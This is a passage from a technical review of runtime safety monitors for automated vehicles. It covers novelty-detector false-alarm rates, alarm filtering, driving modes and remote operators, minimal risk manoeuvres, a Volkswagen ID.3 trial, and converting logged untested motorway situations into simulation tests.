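Average precision would fall somewhat in any case, because the whole image contains many more normal pixels that a detector can get wrong. FPR95 does not depend on the proportion of normal pixels, so its rise shows that the detector flags much of the ordinary surroundings as unfamiliar. A designer can restrict the monitor to the road region, but then it won't check an unfamiliar vehicle about to enter from a driveway until the vehicle reaches the road.

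Computing time is less of an obstacle. de Martino and colleagues ran their version at 75 images a second on an embedded computer that could fit in a vehicle, about 18 times as fast as the original. But they measured this speed on images 640 pixels wide and the 87.46% on images 2,048 pixels wide, so a designer cannot count on both at once.

Nearly all of this work uses camera images. *DriveOSS* (2026) adds a benchmark for finding anomalies in 3D data.

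### What a threshold costs on the road

A monitor with its threshold at the 99th percentile can still raise false alarms often. At 10 images a second, a car records 36,000 images an hour. If 1% of familiar images lie above the threshold, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. The 8% rate that the redesigned autoencoder produced on known digits would mean 2,880 false alarms an hour, and the comparison method's 20% rate would mean 7,200.

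Rausch and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than misses. That is reasonable for a single decision, but a car that reacts to an alarm every few seconds can hardly drive, and its operators would soon ignore the monitor or switch it off.

The 8% false-alarm rate is surprising, because a 99th-percentile threshold should give about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, eight or more false alarms in 100 images would occur about once in 100,000 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Rausch and colleagues probably took the percentile from the training images. A network usually rebuilds the images it was trained on better than new ones of the same kind, so this would have made the threshold too low. Engineers should set the threshold on familiar images kept out of training.

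Such a set would have to be very large. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the threshold must let through all but one in 36,000 familiar images, which puts it at roughly the 99.997th percentile. On average, fewer than one in 30,000 images would lie above it, so a dataset of that size is too small to locate the threshold. Engineers would need 360,000 independent images to expect even ten above it.

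Raising the threshold also means missing more novelties. *TRIM* (2026), a study of a monitor that uses the internal activity of a 3D object detector, shows how steep this trade-off can be. When its best version caught half of the target cases, it also raised false alarms on 24% of the rest. The false-alarm rate rose to 50% when catching 80% of the target cases, and to 76% when catching 95%. At 99%, every version had a false-alarm rate above 90%, so the alarm would sound almost all the time.

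False alarms matter even more when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a car meets one such scene an hour, the scene appears in 30 images over three seconds, and the monitor flags 95% of them. The monitor then raises about 29 correct alarms alongside the 360 false ones, so only 7% of the flagged images show anything new.

### Filtering alarms over time

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would go about 28 hours between false alarms.

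Consecutive frames are not independent. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) points out that an anomaly in one frame is likely to appear in the following frames too, which is why filtering preserves real detections. But an odd shadow or a wet patch of road is also likely to persist. Suppose a false alarm in one frame is followed by another 90% of the time. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 36 episodes, 29 of which last at least three frames. The filter removes only a fifth of the episodes, leaving about 800 times as many false alarms as we would expect if frames were independent.

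In *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one modestly lowered the false-alarm rate at 95% recall, from 83% to 77%.

The car also keeps moving during the wait. At 50 km/h, it covers 2.8 m in the 0.2 seconds between the first frame and the third.

A running total makes better use of the scores than counting alarms, because it takes into account how far each one exceeds the normal level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − c)

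At each frame, the monitor adds the current error eₜ to a running total Sₜ, subtracts a constant c, and raises an alarm if the total reaches a limit h. Suppose the error averages 1 in familiar scenes and 3 in unfamiliar ones, with c = 2 and h = 6. A single frame with an error of 5 raises the total from 0 to 3, but it soon falls back. An unfamiliar scene adds about 1 per frame, so it triggers the alarm after about six frames, or 0.6 seconds at 10 frames per second. Doubling h makes false alarms much rarer but also doubles the delay.

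Statisticians call this change-point detection, and it offers more useful measures than a percentage of images. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the mean time to a false alarm and the worst-case average detection delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) likewise aims for the shortest possible delay under a set limit on false alarms. A designer can translate both measures into hours between needless stops and metres travelled before the car reacts.

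The monitors in both papers check software that predicts the paths of other vehicles. Its errors can be measured moments later, once those vehicles have moved. Both monitors assume that familiar driving can switch between a state with small errors and one with large errors, so a change from a quiet road to a busy junction need not count as something new. The same precaution would make sense for image scores, since a wooded road probably has higher errors than an open motorway even when both are familiar.

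### Trained is not the same as tested

Learned detectors also change what the quantitative monitor checks. It checks whether the current image resembles the training images, rather than whether the car has passed a test in the current situation. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) defines an external anomaly in these terms, as something in the surroundings whose representation has a low likelihood under the training data.

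The Clausthal papers treat the two questions as one. Rausch and colleagues describe the monitor as checking whether a situation "has been trained or tested during development". Aslam and colleagues first define it by coverage in development and testing, then by whether an object is anomalous relative to the training data. The answers to the two questions will agree in many scenes but differ in several ordinary cases.

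| Case | Learned detector | Store of passed tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training images include the scene, but no test does | Known | New |
| The car failed a test, and engineers then trained on the recording | Known | New until the car passes |
| The car passed a test with an object that is absent from the training data | Novel | Known |
| Engineers changed only the planning software | Known, as before | New until they rerun the tests |

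Retraining is the most worrying case. When engineers add a recording to the training data, the detector stops raising an alarm about similar scenes, as happened with the lying pedestrian in the test-car trial. It stops whether or not the car now handles those scenes correctly. For example, the perception software may have learned to recognise the person while the planning software still steers too close. Only a new test can show this, and engineers no longer get the alarm that might have prompted them to run one.

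The third case arises because developers of learned software rightly keep their test images out of the training data, since a model can memorise what it was trained on. If the tests include a sofa on the road but the training data do not, the car may raise an alarm at the next sofa even after 50 tests in which it avoided the sofa.

The front of an oncoming car is very common in street images, so a detector that examines one image at a time has no basis for flagging a wrong-way driver as unfamiliar, even though the car should never appear in that lane of a motorway. Bogdoll distinguishes such anomalies, which depend on place or on behaviour over time, from unknown objects. The scores in the benchmark table are mostly evidence about unknown objects.

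It also matters whether the detector and the perception software learned from the same data. The small version of PixOOD takes its image features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and learns what is normal from Cityscapes, a dataset with 2,975 training images of streets. A carmaker's perception software will have been trained on other images, so a detector fitted to Cityscapes could raise alarms about things that were common in the software's training data and miss things that were absent from it. Rausch and colleagues avoid this by training the autoencoder on the same data as the perception software and retraining it whenever the software gets new data. If engineers update only one of the two, the detector no longer matches the software in the car.

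*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats such detectors as one part of runtime monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, data flow, context and model outputs. A record of passed tests belongs among these checks too. A designer who wants the learned detector itself to show whether a situation has been tested could fit it to images from tests that the current software passed, and discard those images when the software changes. The result would still be weaker evidence than an exact match, because a low score shows only that an image is close to tested ones by the network's own measure. An engineer also cannot trace that score to a particular test, which Mauritz's list makes possible.

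## Combining the two verdicts and choosing a reaction

Both monitors give a yes or no in every processing cycle, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows what each combination means for a car with Mauritz's original pair of monitors. The last column gives each combination's share of his recording from the A2 motorway.

| Verdicts | What may be concluded | Urgency | What the vehicle might do | Share on the A2 |
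| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and tested | The action breaks no rule, and the car has passed a test in this situation | None | Drive normally | 0.68% |
| Correct but untested | The action breaks no rule, but no test shows how the software behaves here | Usually low | Warn a driver, slow down, skip optional manoeuvres | 96.62% |
| Incorrect though tested | The car broke a rule in a situation where it once passed a test, so the test record is unreliable | High | Block the action, use a backup or stop | 0% |
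| Incorrect and untested | The car broke a rule, and its backup may be untested here too | High | Block the action, use a backup or stop | 2.70% |

Mauritz counts only "correct and tested" as assured, and ranks a violation as more urgent than an untested situation.

This ranking is reasonable on average but can be badly wrong in particular cases. Moving into the path of a wrong-way driver can be classed as "correct but untested" even if it leaves less than two seconds before a crash. Starting a lane change 0.45 m off the lane centre breaks the 0.4 m rule but hardly endangers anyone. The verdicts do not show how much time is left, so the component that chooses the reaction also needs distances and speeds.

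The combination "incorrect though tested" should never occur, and Mauritz would revise the abstraction if it did. The cause could also be a different internal state of the software, or a recording from a failed test that was stored by mistake. Until engineers find the cause, they have reason to doubt other matches too.

The A2 figures limit how strongly a car can react to an untested situation. If the shares refer to processing cycles, the car was in tested situations for only about two and a half seconds of an almost six-minute drive. A car that left its normal mode in every untested situation would hardly ever drive in normal mode. Either the reaction must be mild enough to sustain for hours, or the store must cover far more traffic.

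### Where the match with ISO 21448 fails

The four areas in ISO 21448 do not match the four combinations of verdicts, because "known" does not mean "tested" and "hazardous" does not mean "incorrect".

| Area in ISO 21448 | Verdicts the monitors may give |
| --- | --- |
| Known, not hazardous | Correct and tested, or correct but untested if no passed test contains it |
| Known, hazardous | Untested, if the car has only failed tests in it |
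| Unknown, hazardous | Incorrect if a rule covers the hazard, otherwise correct. Usually untested, but tested if the description leaves out what is new |
| Unknown, not hazardous | Usually correct but untested |

The known hazardous area is the hardest to handle. If the store contains only passed tests, a car that stays in its lane beside the convoy it failed to cross gets the verdict "correct but untested", the same as for a harmless new arrangement of traffic. A designer could add a second store of situations recorded shortly before a test failed. A match with that store would justify a stronger reaction than unfamiliarity alone.

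The standard has no separate area for "incorrect though tested". If a scenario that developers had considered harmless turned out to be dangerous, they would move it to the known hazardous area. The standard's categories also apply to whole scenarios during development, while the monitors' verdicts can change several times a second on the road.

### What each reaction needs

Mauritz lists several possible reactions without choosing between them. The car can hand control to the driver in reasonable time, replace the faulty part with a backup component, or start a routine that stops the car where it is or in the emergency lane. For an untested situation, he thinks it may be enough to alert the driver, who then watches the traffic and intervenes if necessary.

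**A warning** needs a driver who is present and has time to react. At 130 km/h, a driver who takes ten seconds to look up and understand the scene travels 361 m in that time. With the A2 store, the warning would be on almost continuously, and drivers would soon ignore it.

**A lower speed** shortens the braking distance and gives everyone more time, but it can also remove an escape route. Suppose the car is driving at 30 m/s and a vehicle behind it in the left lane is driving at 32 m/s. The difference of 2 m/s is in the lower speed band. If the car slows to 25 m/s, the difference becomes 7 m/s and the rule about fast vehicles forbids a change to the left. Below 10 m/s, the assistant's requirements forbid all lane changes in normal traffic, so a car heading for the emergency lane must get there before its speed drops below 10 m/s, or the requirements need an exception for emergencies.

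A backup component must not share the fault that caused the alarm. For the lane change assistant, a simple backup is readily available because the abstract function has already computed the permitted actions. If the assistant selects Left and only Ego is permitted, the backup can keep the car in its lane and control the distance to the vehicle ahead.

This backup also needs testing, but far less. In the most detailed description of the eight zones, the zone ahead has only five possible states, compared with 390,625 combinations for all eight. Testing a lane-keeping backup in every state of the zone ahead is feasible, although a car cutting in from the next lane could still create a situation those tests didn't cover.

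The standards use two terms for **a controlled stop**. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the act of bringing the vehicle to a stop, and the minimal risk condition is the stopped state it is meant to reach. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that this condition is only the least risky one available and may still be unacceptable. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, add that stopping without analysing the surroundings does not qualify as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

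### Why a full stop can cause a crash

How hard the car brakes largely determines whether a full stop on a highway leads to the rear-end collision that Mauritz warns of. In the example below, both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 20 m apart. The driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 8 m/s².

| Braking of the automated car | Distance it needs to stop | What happens behind it |
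| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | The follower hits it after 2.4 s, at a speed difference of 43 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 113 m | The gap shrinks to 11 m |
| 2 m/s² | 225 m | The gap shrinks to 17 m |

Hard braking makes sense only if the car would otherwise hit something ahead. If an unfamiliar arrangement of traffic triggers the alarm and the road ahead is free for 300 m, gentle braking is clearly better. The component that chooses the reaction must therefore take into account the gap behind the car as well as the distance to any obstacle ahead. The safety area on the delivery vans extends in the direction of travel, so it provides no information about vehicles behind.

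The danger also exists on urban roads. In earlier work, several members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the follower's reaction time, and concluded that this response can be unsafe.

A car that has stopped without a collision is still an obstacle. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe because the surrounding traffic is moving so much faster. A stop on the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, and a stop in town is less critical than one on a motorway. They also argue that if a stretch of road allows no acceptable stop, the car should perhaps not drive itself there at all, even if it handles normal traffic well. This seems right, and it means engineers need to choose the car's reaction before deciding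 where it may drive.

### Mode control

In the later cages, a component called mode control combines the monitor's results with requests from the remote control centre and selects a driving mode. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* describes five:

| Driving mode | What happens | Who is responsible for driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully autonomous | The vehicle drives without restrictions and keeps the larger safety area free | The driving system |
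| Limited autonomous | The vehicle drives more slowly, with a smaller safety area | The driving system and the remote operator together |
| Remote manual | The operator drives from the control centre | The remote operator |
| In-place manual | Somebody in the vehicle drives | The person in the vehicle |
| Emergency stop | The vehicle brakes to a standstill | The safety driver, normally the remote operator |

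*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) ranks the modes by how much human intervention they involve. Fully autonomous driving needs none, limited autonomous driving needs an intermediate amount, and manual driving and the emergency stop need the most. The paper calls a switch to a mode with more intervention "graceful degradation" because the vehicle gives up part of its function instead of failing outright.

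Without human help, the vehicle can only drive normally or stop. The monitor can trigger an emergency stop, but only a human can release it or select the limited mode. Aniculaesei and colleagues treat every violation as critical and leave non-critical failures to future work. They also want the vehicle to be able to request the limited mode without stopping first, so that it could steer around an obstacle under supervision. This version has no quantitative monitor, but they plan to use one later to inform the choice of mode.

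In the delivery scenario, responsibility moves back and forth between the van and its operator. When a rubbish bin narrows the road, the van stops and the operator switches it to the limited mode. The van passes the bin and asks to return to full autonomy, and the operator confirms. When a person playing with a ball blocks the road, the operator waits until the road is clear and then restores full autonomy directly. When leaves cover the camera, the operator cannot solve the problem remotely, so they ask the postman to remove the leaves.

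The team tried this on the model car and on the full-size van PLUTO. On the test track, they covered PLUTO's camera with a translucent bag, and the van stopped until someone removed the bag and the operator released the van. The 2025 paper gives the speeds for the obstacle test as 5 to 20 m/s, which is probably a misprint for the 5 to 20 km/h reported in 2023.

Mode control is a state machine built in SCADE, a development tool for safety-critical embedded software. A model checker can search every state the machine can reach for one that breaks a stated property. This can show, for example, that the vehicle never leaves the emergency stop without a human request, but not that stopping was sensible in the traffic at the time. Aniculaesei and colleagues say the handover is safe only if delays between the vehicle and the control centre are negligible. With a half-second delay at 50 km/h, the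 vehicle is 7 m ahead of where the operator sees it.

### What a remote operator can and cannot do

When the monitor triggers an emergency stop, responsibility passes to an operator who has not yet seen the scene. Kröger and Brettin describe the job as difficult because the operator must suddenly understand the vehicle, its surroundings and the cause of the stop after a long, monotonous period, perhaps while supervising other vehicles. The operator relies mainly on the stopped vehicle's own sensors, which may be what failed.

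Moving the vehicle has risks too. The connection could drop halfway, a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options, staying put and moving.

The number of alarms matters as much as how hard they are to resolve. Suppose each vehicle makes one emergency stop per hour of driving, and an operator needs five minutes on average to resolve it. An operator in charge of six vehicles would be busy almost half the time, and more than a third of new stops would have to wait. A learned detector that raises hundreds of false alarms an hour could not be used to trigger emergency stops.

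A lost connection is most dangerous when the remote operator is driving. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. An operator guides it through, and the connection fails while the car is among construction workers. The operator can no longer control the car, and its own driving system was not designed for the site. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a dedicated system for the minimal risk manoeuvre, and would allow remote driving only where that system can bring the car to an adequate stop. The cage triggers its emergency stop on board, so it needs no connection, but that stop is simple braking, with the problems described above.

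The law also restricts who may restart the vehicle. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules let the vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. In Germany, the operator approves a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or suggests another if the vehicle asks for one. In Switzerland, as they read the rules, only a driver on site may move a vehicle that cannot move itself, which would rule out using the cage's remote manual mode to do this.

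Requiring that the cause be gone makes sense for a blocked lens but is awkward for an untested situation. The surrounding traffic may change within a second, and the next situation will probably be untested too. An operator can judge that the road looks safe, but the situation remains untested.

### Dropping a model or switching to rules

The 2026 architecture applies the idea of degradation to perception. In normal operation, a fusion step merges the learned models' object lists into one picture for the planning software. The two monitors trigger different changes:

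- **The models disagree.** The function monitor raises a flag, the voter excludes the model that deviates too far, and fusion continues with the others.
- **The scene contains an anomaly.** The anomaly monitor raises a flag, and a switch replaces all the learned models with the rule-based path that groups laser points into simple shapes.

The reasoning is that a disagreement suggests an error in one model, while an object unlike those in the training data could make all of them unreliable. After the switch, the vehicle may continue under restrictions or make a minimal risk manoeuvre. In Mauritz's design, a violation calls for the stronger reaction, whereas here the successor to the quantitative monitor triggers the more drastic change.

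The restrictions have to match what the rule-based path can detect. If it detects obstacles reliably only up to 15 m away, and the brakes act after 0.3 s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², the vehicle can drive at no more than about 39 km/h and still stop in time. A car travelling at 100 km/h when the switch happens would be too fast to stop within that range, so it should start braking at once.

Switching from the learned models to the rules could also remove a known object from the planning software's list. If the learned models have been tracking a pedestrian and the rules do not detect one, the software might treat the road as clear. A designer should keep the old objects on the list until the rule-based system has confirmed that the space is empty.

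### The Volkswagen ID.3 trial

Aslam and colleagues tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. The car's roof box held three laser scanners and four cameras, but they used only the front scanner and one front camera. They also used the car's depth camera and its satellite positioning sensor, which supplied the speed and steering angle. One open-source model detected objects in the camera images and another in the laser data. The anomaly monitor used only the camera.

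To test the function monitor, the team fixed a poster of a car to a box and placed it in the ID.3's path. The camera model classified it as a truck. The LiDAR model recorded a few scattered points but did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the poster entered the safety area, the function monitor reported the inconsistency and the car made an emergency stop.

Stopping was right, because there was a box on the road whatever the poster showed. The planned reaction might have done worse, since the voter has no majority to go by with only two models. If it had excluded the camera model, the remaining list would have shown no vehicle there, and the car might have driven into the box. If it had excluded the LiDAR model, the list would have included a truck that did not exist, but the car would at least have had something to brake for.

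In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay down on the road in front of the car. The training data included pedestrians, but none in this posture. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. The team retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, the monitor raised no alarm, and the car did not make an emergency stop.

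This result shows that a recorded anomaly can become a recognised object, and Aslam and colleagues present it as evidence that the system improves with experience. But a person was still lying in the car's path, and the paper does not report how the car responded. The team repeated the scene it had just used for training, so the result is weak evidence that the system would recognise people in other postures, clothes or light.

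The planned switch might not have helped in the same scene. If it had been active and the emergency stop had not, the car would have handed control to rules designed to detect upright pedestrians, which might have missed the person who caused the alarm.

The trial was a qualitative demonstration with two kinds of staged scene, and Aslam and colleagues give no error rates. One detection of one anomaly is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 5%. The trial also did not measure how often the monitors would stop the car needlessly in ordinary traffic. The team evaluated each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the backup perception. Both alarms led to an emergency stop. Tests on public roads are to follow.

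### When alarms coincide or conflict

Aslam and colleagues leave the interaction between their two monitors to future work, so a designer has to work out the priorities.

If the models disagree and the scene also contains an anomaly, the anomaly should usually determine the reaction. A vote between learned models is weak evidence when none of them was trained on such an object, and the model that deviates may be the only one that is right. The exception is a suspected fault in the laser scanner. If mud on the scanner causes the disagreement while the camera shows something unfamiliar, switching to the rule-based path would make the car depend entirely on the dirty sensor. The car should instead slow down and stop, using whatever the camera model still detects.

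Agreement between the models should not cancel an anomaly alarm either, because two models can make the same mistake.

A second alarm can also arrive while the car is reacting to the first. Suppose the car is moving to the hard shoulder after a rule violation when the quantitative monitor reports an untested situation. Stopping immediately could leave the car across two lanes, so it should complete the manoeuvre unless something is in its path.

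These cases suggest ranking alarms by how soon harm could follow, instead of giving one monitor permanent priority:

1. If something solid is in the braking path, brake as hard as necessary, even if an operator has asked the vehicle to continue.
2. If the driving system selects a forbidden action that has not yet begun, withhold it and choose a permitted one.
3. If the models disagree or the scene contains an anomaly, slow down and treat every object that any perception path reports as real.
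4. If the behaviour is correct but the situation is untested, skip optional manoeuvres such as overtaking and record the scene.

The car needs a separate rule for returning to normal driving. Abstract situations change so often that a car that followed each verdict at once could speed up and slow down continually. It should enter a cautious mode immediately but leave it only after the verdicts have been favourable for several seconds. With Mauritz's small store, the verdicts might not stay favourable that long at any point in the drive.

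## Turning recorded alarms into new tests

After an alarm, the cage also writes a log entry that engineers can use to improve the next version. Mauritz keeps a separate log for each monitor because the two kinds of entry require different work.

An entry from the qualitative monitor contains the type of violation, the abstract situation and the situations that led up to it. It goes to the people responsible for the requirements, design and code, since one of the three is probably wrong. They should first check that the violation happened, because missing ramp data or a disputed lane marking can cause a false alarm. If the code departs from a sound requirement, only the code has to change, but if the requirement is wrong, they also have to revise the design, safety analysis and code that depend on it.

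An entry from the quantitative monitor goes to the test engineers because it identifies a situation missing from the test suite but doesn't point programmers to a fault. A violation in an untested situation belongs in both logs, and every violation in Mauritz's two motorway recordings was of this kind. The developers need the entry to find the fault, and the test engineers need it to build a test for the repair.

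### From log entries to a scenario

The log of untested situations is a long list of snapshots. Engineers first group entries that follow each other closely into clusters and drop consecutive repeats. A situation that lasted 40 cycles then appears once, so the scenario keeps the order of events but loses their timing. If a cluster contains only one situation, the stored history usually shows what led up to it, except just after the system has started.

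A simulator needs instructions for every vehicle, so the next step is to work out how each one moved. If a vehicle is directly ahead in one snapshot and ahead in the right-hand lane in the next, it has probably changed lanes. The automated car's own movements are harder to see because the description always places it in the centre. When it moves one lane left, all the other vehicles appear to shift one lane right.

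Mauritz therefore proposes a search that begins with the car's own possible manoeuvres and then adds those of the other vehicles one at a time. After each addition, the search discards every combination that does not fit the next snapshot. Discarding them early matters because ten vehicles with five possible moves each allow almost ten million combinations. The search also includes "ghost objects", hypothetical vehicles just outside the described area, to explain cars that suddenly appear.

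The search excludes moves that the road markings forbid, such as a lane change across a solid line. This saves computation, but drivers do cross solid lines, and the search would then discard the true explanation of a dangerous event.

The resulting scenarios can be very long, and a small deviation early in a simulation can spoil the rest. Engineers therefore cut them into short pieces, each with a lead-in, a manoeuvre and a follow-up. The lead-in shows why the car acted, and the follow-up shows whether it reached a safe state. Mauritz suggests using the longest lead-in and follow-up known for that manoeuvre, to be cautious.

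### When one change has several explanations

Suppose a snapshot contains one vehicle directly behind the car and another behind it in the left lane. In the next snapshot, only a vehicle behind in the left lane remains. There are at least two explanations:

- The vehicle directly behind dropped out of range, and the one in the left lane stayed where it was.
- The vehicle in the left lane dropped out of range, and the one directly behind moved into that lane.

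The second case is more demanding for a lane change assistant, because the other driver may be about to overtake just as the car is about to move left. Passing a test of the first case is weak evidence that the assistant can handle the second, yet both cases produce the same two snapshots. Mauritz recommends considering every valid combination, but in his own study he arbitrarily chose one sequence for each scenario.

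Logging the vehicles' identification numbers could remove much of this ambiguity, even though the comparison with stored situations has to ignore those numbers. If the tracking software uses the same number for a vehicle in successive cycles, the log will show which of the two vehicles is still there.

Engineers can also join the beginning of one recorded drive to the end of another if the two share a situation, creating a scenario that neither drive contained. The join may be physically impossible, though, because the description of the shared situation does not include exact speeds. For example, another vehicle might be 4 m/s faster than the car in the first recording and 20 m/s slower in the second, with both relative speeds in the lower band. Mauritz calls for realism checks on such combinations.

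### Filling in speeds and distances

In one scenario that Mauritz took from the A2, a slower vehicle appears ahead in the car's lane. It moves to the right-hand lane and then apparently one lane further. The log records its relative speed only as a band, but the simulation software, Virtual Test Drive, requires an absolute speed. The invented values below all fit the same log entry if the car drives at 36 m/s (130 km/h) and the other vehicle appears 150 m ahead.

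| Other vehicle's speed | Difference | Time until the car reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 m/s | 1 m/s | 150 s |
| 28 m/s | 8 m/s | 19 s |
| 16 m/s | 20 m/s | 7.5 s |

One abstract scenario should therefore lead to several test cases, with values from the edges and the middle of each band. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since three speeds for each of ten vehicles give 59,049 test cases. Engineers should instead favour combinations that leave the car little time or space.

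They also have to invent whatever the log omits, such as the weather. Storing the measured speeds and distances beside the abstract values would remove most of the guesswork and take little space. Raw sensor data take far more space. The sensors in the Clausthal group's current project produce about 33.3 GB per kilometre, according to Aslam and colleagues, so a ten-second recording at 50 km/h would take about 4.6 GB.

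Mauritz proposes an intermediate model that holds the completed values independently of any one simulator. Standard file formats can partly serve this purpose. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception in Automated Driving Systems* mentions OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE as formats for structured test cases.

Engineers then run the simulation and check that the intended situations occurred. If the car passes, they add the recorded situations to the tested situation knowledge. If it fails, they send the test to the developers and add its situations only after a repaired version passes.

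### The motorway recordings

Mauritz tried this cycle on recordings from two German motorways. He had no prototype vehicle, so he replayed sensor data from earlier test drives through the same version of the highway pilot that had driven the car. The store contained the 77 situations from the original simulated tests.

| | A2 | A39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 5 min 53 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Lanes in each direction | 3 | 2 |
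| Observations, one per cycle | 7,078 | 7,885 |
| Distinct situations | 1,078 | 974 |
| Distinct situations not in the store | 1,071 | 959 |
| Distinct situations with a violation | about 29 | about 19 |

The last two rows are probably estimates. Mauritz gives the tested share on the A2 as 0.68%, which doesn't match any whole number of the 1,078 situations, since seven would be 0.65% and eight would be 0.74%. However, 48 of the 7,078 observations rounds to 0.68%. He seems to have calculated percentages of driving time and applied them to the number of distinct situations.

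This matters most for the violations. On the A2, 2.70% of the observations is about 191 cycles, or nine and a half seconds. Faulty lane changes in the simulated tests lasted three to four seconds each, so two or three of them could account for all the violations on the drive, and the "about 29 situations" are not necessarily 29 separate faults.

Mauritz expects selective recording to spare engineers from searching through ordinary traffic. But with only 77 stored situations, the quantitative monitor would have logged more than 99% of the A2 drive. Recording becomes selective only once the stored situations cover most everyday traffic.

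The counts can still help with planning. The A2 supplied about 182 untested situations per minute and the A39 about 146, so another hour on the A2 would probably extend the test suite faster. But the counts don't measure how dangerous the situations are. Most of any log is everyday traffic, and Mauritz warns that engineers will cover it much sooner than the rare critical situations.

### Seven tests from the A2

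Mauritz selected seven sequences by hand from the A2 log and built one test case from each. The new tests all used a three-lane road and had about ten other vehicles on average, while none of the original tests had more than four.

| Test | Scripted movements | Distinct situations | Situations saved | Cycles with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 69 | 57 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 125 | 113 | 0 |
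| 3 | 14 | 65 | 59 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 43 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 31 | 27 | 105 |
| 6 | 7 | 37 | 33 | 110 |
| 7 | 4 | 53 | 40 | 217 |

The store grew from 77 to 369 situations, and the tested share of the A2 drive rose from 0.68% to 10.37%, or from about 2.4 seconds of driving to 37 seconds. The seven tests needed 24% more simulated cycles than the original 24 tests, so tests based on real traffic matched far more of the drive for a similar amount of simulation. Mauritz is probably right that tests written only from requirements are too simple.

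The assistant failed three of the seven tests, but Mauritz included their recordings because he had so few. They supplied 100 of the 356 saved situations, before he removed duplicates. Under his own rule, he should not have saved any of the 100 on the basis of those tests. The 10.37% is therefore not the share of traffic in which the assistant had passed a test.

Mauritz reports that earlier tests had already covered almost all of the situations in the fifth test, and the assistant had passed the four new tests before it. If any of the fifth test's 105 violations occurred in a situation from a passed test, the assistant behaved both correctly and incorrectly in the same abstract situation, which is the contradiction Mauritz uses to detect a faulty abstraction. Engineers could check this by comparing the situations where violations occurred with those from the passed tests.

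The three failures may also come from a single fault. In the original tests, three faulty lane changes produced 103, 107 and 110 cycles with violations. Two of the new counts, 105 and 110, are very similar, and the third, 217, is about twice as large. Nobody could check this in the code, because the project partner had supplied the assistant only as a binary program. The study therefore tested how to turn an untested situation into a new test, but not how to get from a violation to a repair.

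### Measuring coverage on the same drive

Mauritz derived the seven tests from the A2 recording and then measured coverage on that same recording. Coverage was almost certain to increase, since the tests imitated scenes from the drive. The increase shows that the conversion works to some extent, but not how much of the next drive the tests would cover.

Even on the same drive, roughly two thirds of the new entries seem to match nothing in the A2 recording. The store gained 292 situations, but the additional coverage was about 686 cycles, or about 104 distinct situations at the recording's average of 6.6 cycles per situation. The simulated car makes its own decisions, and an arbitrary choice of speeds or movements can lead to different traffic from the original. The extra situations are legitimate tests if the car passes them, but they do not cover the untested situations found in the log.

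Mauritz used no A39 data to build the new tests, so the A39 could have served as an independent check. But he repeated the evaluation only on the A2, so the effect on unseen traffic is unknown. The A39 would have been a difficult check, since it has two lanes in each direction and all the new tests used three. A second A2 recording from another day would show the effect of new traffic without the added effect of a different road.

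Mauritz nevertheless concludes that tests made from recordings can reach satisfactory coverage of motorways, noting that new situations appeared more slowly as the drives went on. He does not extend this conclusion to urban roads. Six minutes of traffic is too little to support such a forecast, especially with nine tenths of it still uncovered.

Engineers should rank a candidate test by how much coverage it adds to the existing suite. In the study, the fifth new test had high coverage of the A2 drive on its own compared with the other new tests, but it added little to the four before it. The third had only average coverage on its own but raised the total considerably.

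Replaying a recording also cannot show how the drive would have gone with repaired software. If the old version changed lanes and the new one brakes, the recording still continues with the lane change. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also objects to replay because recorded traffic cannot react to what the car now does. Replay is adequate for counting untested situations on a past drive, but testing a repair requires a simulation in which the other vehicles respond.

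### What to recheck after a change

Mauritz requires a changed version to pass every old and new test before it returns to the road. The new tests check whether the repair works, and the old ones whether it has damaged anything else. With the later monitors, the required checks also depend on which part has changed.

| What engineers changed | What they need to recheck |
| --- | --- |
| Planning software | All driving tests, then a new store built from the passes |
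| A requirement or one of its limits | The formulas and value bands, then all driving tests and the store |
| A perception model, through retraining | Accuracy on recordings kept out of training, agreement with the other models, the novelty detector and its threshold, and driving tests that start from sensor data |
| The novelty detector | False alarms in familiar scenes and detection of earlier anomalies |
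| A sensor or its position | Sensor alignment and every check listed for a perception model |

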